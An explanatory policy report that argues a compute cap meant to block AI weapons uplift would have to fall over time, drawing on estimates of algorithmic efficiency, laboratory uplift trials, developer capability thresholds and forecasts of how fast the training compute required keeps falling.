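# Lowering a compute cap as weapons-relevant AI becomes cheaper to train

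## Why a compute cap aimed at weapons would have to fall

A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute of any single AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a large body of data. Most of these operations act on numbers with a decimal point, so engineers count them in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute at which extra duties begin under European Union law.

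One reason to cap training compute is weapons uplift, the help a model gives someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon beyond what that person could manage without it. A regulator worried about uplift picks a level of weapons-relevant capability to keep out of reach, the capability line, and sets the cap below the required compute, the least training compute with which any developer could reach that line. Nobody can test a model's knowledge of biology until the model exists, but compute is convenient to limit because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it.

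The compute needed to train weapons-relevant AI keeps falling because researchers develop better training methods and assemble better data, which let them get more capability out of each operation. This yield is usually called algorithmic efficiency, though it depends as much on the data as on the algorithms. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI suspects, in the newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that better data account for most of the recent gains.

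### One capability at two dates

The image classifier AlexNet set off the modern boom in neural networks in 2012. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites measurements showing that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's accuracy with 97.7% less compute. The compute needed fell roughly 43-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year. This yearly factor is the catch-up rate, r.

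Suppose a regulator in 2012 had tried to keep image recognition as good as AlexNet's out of reach by capping training at half of AlexNet's compute. If efficiency had improved smoothly, the cap would have failed after about fifteen months, and by 2019 it would have allowed training runs more than twenty times larger than necessary. Real progress is less even. Pilz and colleagues add in the 2025 conference version of the paper that gains tend to arrive as separate inventions, so the cap could have failed earlier or later than the average suggests. For recent language models, the compute needed falls faster, by anywhere from 3-fold to about 60-fold a year according to the analyses in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

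The price of training a model can fall faster than the compute it requires. In a January 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who once worked at OpenAI, described training a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The original run took 32 chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's took eight newer chips for three hours and cost about $73. Some of that 600-fold saving comes from better software and data, and some from chips that do more operations per dollar. Only the software and data lower the required compute, because a cap limits the number of operations, whatever their price. Cheaper chips let more people afford a given number of operations, which affects when a cap starts to apply to equipment that ordinary people own.

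### The argument

1. The danger lies at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice to a weapon is as dangerous five years behind the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given date) as it was on the day it led. See *Choosing the capability to block and estimating the compute that reaches it now*.
2. The required compute for a fixed capability falls every year. See *Measuring how fast the required compute falls* and, for the skills that matter to weapons, *Checking whether the general rate holds for biology and chemistry*.
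3. A cap that stays put therefore comes to permit the danger. This step is arithmetic, and it stands or falls with the first two.
4. So the cap must fall at least as fast as the required compute. See *Choosing a rule and a legal procedure for lowering the cap*, and *Deciding when to stop lowering the cap* for whether the obligation ever lapses.
5. If nothing stops the trend, the cap ends at the level of ordinary hardware. See *Calculating when the cap reaches ordinary hardware*, and *Slowing the fall by restricting research on algorithms* for the "if".

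For the third step, let R be the compute required today and r the factor by which it falls each year. After t years the required compute is R / rᵗ, so a fixed cap C holds only until R / rᵗ = C, at t = log(R/C) / log r. At AlexNet's rate, a cap set at a tenth of the required compute lasts a little over four years. At Ho's best guess for language models, a tenfold fall each year, it lasts one year. Because t grows with the logarithm of the margin R/C, a hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. The margin also has to outlast the review interval T, the number of years between adjustments of the cap.

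The case for lowering the cap assumes that the dangerous level of capability stays fixed, but in some fields it can rise as the best models improve. Pilz and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example. A company with the strongest models can use them to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, which makes older attack tools much less effective. If weapons worked this way, the cap might never need to fall. But Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour the attacker, and note that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. A fixed threshold is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons than for most other misuses of AI.

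Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold need not fall faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. Society may also get better at coping, so that a model of the same ability poses less risk. Pilz and colleagues mention screening of DNA orders and controls on laboratory equipment, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even after the knowledge has spread. A cap tied to expected harm could therefore fall more slowly than one tied strictly to capability, by an amount that depends on how well such barriers work.

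Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide what follows. A cap rules out that second step because it stops the model from being trained. A cap can also miss capable specialised models. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A single A100 could do that much work in four days. A general cap low enough to stop specialised tools of this size would forbid nearly all modern AI, so the case for a falling cap applies only to large general-purpose models.

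### Who gets the capability, and when

Much of this reasoning relies on a model by Pilz and colleagues, in which AI performance rises with spending on training. The model combines two functions. The first, f_h, converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The second, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms become more efficient. As both improve, the curve of performance against spending shifts up and to the left.

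Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more and more actors can do it (the access effect). The same spending also yields higher performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first (the performance effect).

In one example, nobody has "Capability X" at first. As training becomes more efficient, a large company reaches X, then a mid-sized firm, and finally an individual with a small budget. The mid-sized firm and the individual get there without increasing their spending. By the time the individual reaches X, the large company has developed something stronger.

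Both effects bear on a cap. Under a cap C, the best model that anyone can lawfully train has performance f_a(C), which rises every year, so the performance effect alone would carry a law-abiding company over the capability line. Because of the access effect, the number of people with enough hardware to cross the line in secret also keeps growing. Lowering the cap deals with the law-abiding company, but it deals with the secret trainers only if enforcement can reach ever smaller machines.

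A cap that falls exactly at the catch-up rate also has a drawback, because it holds the best lawful model at constant performance. Pilz and colleagues count on the big developers' lead for early warning and for building defences, but they also describe how smaller actors keep improving and close the gap when leaders hit such a ceiling. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread the critical period, and they think governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. A cap on everybody also gains time, but it may leave defenders with weaker tools.

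The simple model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone shares in each improvement, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds exactly, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Secrecy slows the spread of improvements. OpenAI, for example, published the details of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, greatly speed up the spread of capabilities. Once a developer has released one above the capability line, the compute required to train such a model hardly matters, because others can use it without training their own.

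Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls in between. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The usual way of counting training compute leaves out the operations used to train the teacher, so a small model like this could stay under a cap that its teacher exceeded. Ho also notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not take anyone past the best model already trained. Distillation would therefore weaken a cap much less if the cap were imposed before any model reached weapons-relevant capability than if it were imposed afterwards.

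### Limits that rise and limits that fall

Most compute limits in actual law trigger oversight rather than prohibit training, and the pressure is to raise them. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. The legal test behind the number is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the models at the frontier at any given time, and conclude that the number ought to move with them.

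So far, the pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

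A limit that tracks a capability has to fall because reaching the same capability takes less and less compute. Developers keep using more compute for their largest training runs, by about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler, so a limit that tracks the frontier rises. If both limits started at 10²⁵ FLOP, the frontier limit would be about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years. The capability limit would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 300 times lower, even if the compute needed fell only at AlexNet's modest rate.

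The AI Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it reflects the state of the art. An algorithmic improvement is a reason to lower a capability limit, but it can be a reason to raise a frontier limit, because more small companies and university groups will cross the old number and need oversight. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both considerations and do not claim to resolve the conflict. A regime could use both kinds of limit, with a cap and a lower threshold above which developers must declare their training runs and admit inspectors. Whenever the cap was lowered, the threshold would have to be lowered too.

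### Where the idea comes from

Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe described the access and performance effects in 2020, when they asked what would happen as AI systems learned from fewer examples. Pilz and colleagues later applied both effects to compute. Separately, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for a falling limit in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article. He asked for a worldwide ceiling on the compute used to train any AI system, and told governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

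He feared that superhuman AI would kill everyone, rather than that it would help people build weapons. His ceiling was part of a much harsher programme that included shutting down every large computing cluster and, if necessary, bombing rogue ones. He considered a single exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on internet text, but he would have dropped it at the first complication. Anyone capping compute to prevent biological weapons would examine those systems first. His reasoning for lowering the ceiling still applies unchanged to a weapons cap, since it requires only that some level of capability must stay out of reach.

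Ho writes in a 2026 essay that shortly after frontier models become good enough to help novices make bioweapons, "the novices will have enough compute to train these LLMs [large language models] themselves." He says this depends on efficiency improving fast and on the improvements being easy for others to copy.

He also gives a reason to doubt that the required compute will keep falling to what a novice owns. Some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of recent progress comes from such inventions, the savings could shrink as the required compute approaches a novice's level. Ho considers the question unsettled, partly because those experiments were tiny compared with commercial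 training runs.

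## Choosing the capability to block and estimating the compute that reaches it now

A cap needs a starting value before anyone can work out how fast to lower it. That value depends on how much compute it now takes to train a model with the capability the cap is meant to block. A regulator can estimate that compute in five steps.

1. State the capability line in words: whom the model helps, and to do what.
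2. Choose a test that a model passes only if it has reached the line.
3. List the general-purpose models that pass (specialised biological models need separate treatment).
4. Find the one whose training took the least compute.
5. Correct that figure for compute the developer spent after the main training run, for weak elicitation (testers failing to draw out everything a model can do), and for numbers that developers keep secret.

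The procedure yields an upper bound on the required compute R, because R can be no larger than the smallest training compute C(m) of any passing model m on the list. A model that fails is much less informative, because it shows only that one developer's recipe fell short at that level of compute, and another developer may have a better one. So a regulator also has to judge how far R lies below the upper bound.

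### Lines for novices and lines for experts

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one capability threshold for novices and another for experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's novice threshold. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats, where "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do without the model. OpenAI's next level, Critical, covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

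Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a novice line, CB-1, and an expert line, CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

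Small differences in how the capability is worded can change the cap. High requires only that novices can create a known threat, while CB-1 also requires that they can deploy it, on a catastrophic scale, so a model could meet High without meeting CB-1. The summary at the front of Anthropic's card is looser than the full definition and mentions only helping someone synthesise a known weapon. If a legislature copied the looser wording, more models would qualify, the least compute used to train any of them would probably be lower, and the cap would start lower.

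OpenAI first applied its High rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer (Fortune, 2025). It did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI (2026) has since announced its first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra, but that rating concerns cybersecurity.

Anthropic has treated Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2. The decision about CB-2 is getting harder. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic decided against CB-2 because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

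Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it did not trigger CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but the graders have never given a team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

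A regulator can borrow these capability thresholds but should be careful with the companies' judgments about which models meet them. Both companies apply the novice label when they can no longer rule out the danger, which happens before the danger is proven. They also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can reasonably do that as it learns more, but a legal cap needs a fixed definition, because changing the threshold immediately changes the compute needed to reach it, even if no model has changed.

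The novice line is the natural choice for a cap because far more people are novices than experts. Blocking it should also block the higher line, since a model good enough to replace a leading specialist could presumably coach a beginner too.

### Why a test score is not uplift

Written tests are cheap and quick to run. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting questions, some with images, on which expert virologists average 0.221. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. According to METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties by early 2025, but OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. A line set at beating the average virologist would therefore catch models that their own developer considered too weak to help a novice much.

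Controlled trials measure uplift more directly, by giving AI to some novices and withholding it from others. The effect is large for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied their odds of a right answer by 4.16. The two groups scored about the same on only one test, a long-form virology test.

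The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone received safety training and a lesson in using AI, then worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. Assessors judged each result without knowing which group it came from.

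Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

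This result may mean that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply, or that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. To find out which, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They worked for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, in collaboration with the research organisation RAND.

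One stage of the work required choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original count had 56 people in the AI group choosing correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found only 29 whose final attempt could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded at the bench, which puts the hands-on success rate as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

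Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also for SecureBio, go further and call reliance on laboratory inexperience a weak security strategy, because the simplest misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial's results weaken this argument, since more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed. But they had eight weeks, and someone determined could take longer.

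A trial can at least provide a numerical capability line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If fivefold uplift were the capability line, the mid-2025 models would fall below it, since the interval around their effect ends at 2.62. But trials are slow. The participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had newer models. Trials are therefore better suited to calibrating a written test, by showing at what score real uplift begins, than to checking each new model.

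### The cheapest model near the line

Frontier developers seldom disclose their training compute, so the fourth step relies on open-weight models, whose size and design outsiders can inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates the training compute of two such models in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁴.

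OpenAI tested gpt-oss unusually hard before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills and a seven-figure dollar budget, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They did that training themselves, in biology, and gave the model a web browser.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded gpt-oss had not reached High even after the extra training. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or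 near gpt-oss, in a comparison that also included the Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

With these results the effect of the chosen line becomes visible:

| Capability line | Which models reached it | Required compute, by mid-2025 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Outscoring the average virologist on a written test | o3 easily; the further-trained gpt-oss and probably DeepSeek-R1 | At most about 4–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any further training |
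| Developer cannot rule out real help to novices | ChatGPT agent, then Anthropic's 2026 models; gpt-oss fell just short | Probably somewhat above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial | None of the mid-2025 models in the trial | No upper bound |
| Replacing scarce specialists | None of Anthropic's models up to Mythos 5.2 | No upper bound |

A mid-sized company could afford the compute estimated for the first line, but nobody can give a figure for the last.

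Some corrections raise the estimate and others lower it. The extra training uses compute that the published estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a seven-figure budget would buy between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. An attacker who spent it all could bring the total for gpt-oss to as much as 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the published estimate. Wallace and colleagues also used o3 to write some of the training material, and the count leaves out the compute that went into o3, as it does with distillation.

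Poor elicitation mostly has the opposite effect, making a model look weaker than it is. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had trained further answered and beat the human experts. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models this further training, and acknowledge that they underestimate what those models could do at worst. Anthropic ran many of its Mythos 5.1 tests on an earlier version without safeguards, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. This matters for a cap because people who train their own model in secret will not add safeguards to it.

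Two other suspicions turned out to matter less. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved some other biology data, so the model might have been weaker than its compute allowed. But it scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Running the model many times and taking the most common answer did not help either. MIRI's estimates are approximate, but an error of a factor of two would be small next to the uncertainty over where the line is.

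### A range for December 2026

All of this describes mid-2025, and the required compute has fallen since. Over the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, it falls about 4-fold at a catch-up rate of 3, the lowest among the analyses MIRI has collected, and about 21-fold at a rate of 10, Ho's best guess.

The low end of the range assumes that gpt-oss missed the novice line so narrowly that slightly better methods would have carried it over at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that r = 10. On those assumptions, the required compute is now about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which a hundred A100s could perform in about three months at their rated speed. The evidence for this end is that gpt-oss tied with o3 on SecureBio's tests and that OpenAI rated one of its own newer products High that same summer.

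The high estimate, about 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from assuming that reaching the line in mid-2025 took ten times the compute of gpt-oss, and that r = 3. The factor of ten is a guess, and probably a high one given how close the scores were. The shortfall of gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's own tests supports the high estimate, as does the laboratory trial's finding of little uplift from the strongest models of the time.

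So reaching the novice line probably takes between 2 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP today, a fiftyfold range. A cautious regulator would start the cap below the low end. The low end may itself be an overestimate, because it drops to about 2 × 10²² at the 60-fold rate in MIRI's fastest analysis. MIRI proposes to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with superintelligence in mind. That limit falls inside the range, so regulators could not rely on it to keep weapons uplift out of reach. Repeating the estimate with the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 would narrow the range more than any refinement of the 2025 figures.

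### Spotting a wrong test or a hidden training run

A regulator could schedule laboratory trials on lawful models to check whether the test is too lenient. If novices using the best model trained under the cap did much better than novices without it, the test's threshold was too high, and the cap would have to drop at once. If the test is oversensitive, models score high on it but give novices little uplift in trials, which is roughly what happened in 2025.

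Some faults in a test are visible without a trial. When Anthropic updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences meaningless for CB-1, and they probably are, but under a legal threshold of 0.57 the update would have swapped which of the two models was allowed. Anthropic also plans to drop another biology test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Less of the testing for the expert line can be automated. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that most of it rested on evaluations run by people.

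Hidden compute is harder to detect. One sign would be a model far more capable than others with the same declared compute. Its developer may have found a better method, trained it on a stronger model's outputs, or declared too little. If the developer found a better method, the compute needed to reach the blocked capability has fallen, and the cap should fall too. If it declared too little, the regulator will underestimate the compute needed and set the cap too low. The more dangerous mistake occurs when a developer finds a much more efficient method and keeps it secret, because the regulator then overestimates the compute needed.

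If a model is trained in secret and never released, there is no test score, and the chips are the only trace of the run. MIRI notes that 1,000 chips are much harder to notice than 100,000. A cluster of 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip, is probably too small to monitor reliably. It would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might detect it, but only about five months to perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the low end of the range.

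## Measuring how fast the required compute falls

The drop in required compute since mid-2025 depends mostly on the catch-up rate, for which researchers have defended values from 3 to 20. They disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because people use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different quantities.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls over time. Frontier progress is the yearly advance of the best models that comes from better methods, given some assumption about how fast training compute grows. People who forecast when AI might automate research usually want the frontier figure. It is hard to measure because it depends on how well older methods, such as those of 2012, would have done with today's computers, and nobody spent the money to find out. Researchers extrapolate from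 small training runs instead. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

A compute cap depends on catch-up progress because the regulator wants to know the least compute that can reach a fixed capability. Developers who reach it later have help that the first developer lacked. They know the capability is possible, may have read how the first developer reached it, and may be able to train on the first developer's model outputs.

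Researchers disagree about whether to count the advantage from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, left distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run. Aaron Scher, in a December 2025 MIRI analysis, includes them, arguing that developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones.

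Scher's choice to include distilled models is right for a cap whenever the trainer can get access to a stronger model, either as open weights or as a service whose outputs the trainer can collect. Anthropic already treats its 2026 models as having crossed the novice line, so if a cap began now, models above that line would already exist to distill from. The choice makes little difference to the measured rate, though. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, their estimate moved from about 6-fold a year to about 5-fold. Developers rarely disclose distillation, so the first dataset probably included some distilled models too.

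### Fitting one equation to many models

The standard figure for years was "about 3-fold a year". It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation recorded how well a model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in an older collection of text, the Penn Treebank. The starting point was a known scaling law for the loss L, a measure of prediction error:

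L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, each growing by a constant percentage every year, and fitted those percentages to 231 models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate for compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of h months means r = 2^(12/h), so r is 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites this study, giving the rate as 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

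The figure is mostly of historical interest for a cap in late 2026. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Predicting the next word is also quite different from doing useful tasks. The trend in the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain near that size. Ho and colleagues also said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one, which is what would bring a cap down to the level of ordinary hardware.

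The 2025 paper, by a partly overlapping team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a five-step method with modern tests in place of next-word prediction.

1. Put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. The expected score of model m on test b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty, α a slope, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.
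2. Assume that C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data.
3. Estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ only in size, so that differences in capability come from compute alone. Three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k is 0.168.
4. Use this k to work out b for every other model, and see how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rises by 0.297 a year.
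5. Convert the rise into compute. The yearly fall is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold.

The result depends on twelve models from one company, and because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k change the result a lot. The estimated yearly fall is 4-fold with k from LLaMA 2 alone and 20-fold with k from LLaMA 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 family differs. They distrusted its figure but had no good reason to drop it, and their full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

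They also tried other calculations. Estimating k from every model with a known compute gives only 2.7-fold, but this probably overstates k, because later models have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9-fold, with a range from 3 to 40. This variant is the closest to what a regulator needs, because the most efficient developer determines the required compute.

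Developers in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as those in late 2024 to get the same score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and splits each model's score into contributions from compute, the release period, the developer, and an unexplained remainder. A period effect δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β), where β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. With δ = 0.692 and β = 0.789, the factor is 7.5.

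Spread evenly, that comes to about 3.5-fold a year. But the effect for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was already 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. Either progress stalled in 2024, which few people who used the models would believe, or the method is too imprecise to show when the progress happened.

Shared progress is an average over the field, and the least compute that any model needed fell much faster. For a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15%, it fell 50-fold among ten well-known developers, from about 10²³·¹ FLOP to 10²¹·⁴, and nearly 8,000-fold once Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Spread over the full thirty months of data, those falls are roughly 5-fold and 36-fold a year, but the true rates are higher if the models compared came out less than thirty months apart. Some makers of small models use compute up to 61 times as efficiently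 as others. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A regulator who knows only the typical recipe could therefore overestimate the required compute by a factor of ten or more.

### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

Scher measured the fall without the equations, by combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. For every 5-point threshold on the index from 5 to 60, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them on a logarithmic scale. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that threshold.

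The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year. When Scher gave more weight to lines with many models behind them, the average was 57-fold, which the post's title rounds to 60. After taking earlier research into account, Scher's own estimate for the next year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen make such a fast decline more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. That is a reduction of about 40-fold a year, though one pair from one unusually efficient developer is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

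Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, raised two objections in the discussion under Scher's post. One was that two of the starting points, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Their developers, Meta and xAI, were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, and a trend line that starts from an inefficient model falls steeply once a more efficient developer reaches the same score. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

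The other objection, from Shah, was that the slopes are unstable because the method is too sensitive to choices that ought not to matter. The required compute falls 2-fold a year at the 50-point threshold but 30,000-fold a year at the 45-point threshold. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, some slopes reached the billions or higher.

When Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that the first objection had been wrong as stated, but noted that this was still a large change from removing two data points. Shah preferred the median because outliers barely affect it. They mostly agreed on the second objection. Scher had little confidence in any single number from the method, but took the results as evidence that the rate is closer to 10-fold or 30-fold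 than to 3-fold. Shah also thought 3-fold was too low.

Scher had offered to bet, but Shah replied that settling a bet would take more time than the stake was likely to be worth, and wrote down a forecast instead. Both forecasts start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Each forecaster predicted the least compute that any model would need to reach 65 one year later.

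| Forecaster | Least compute on 29 September 2026 | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | about 13-fold |

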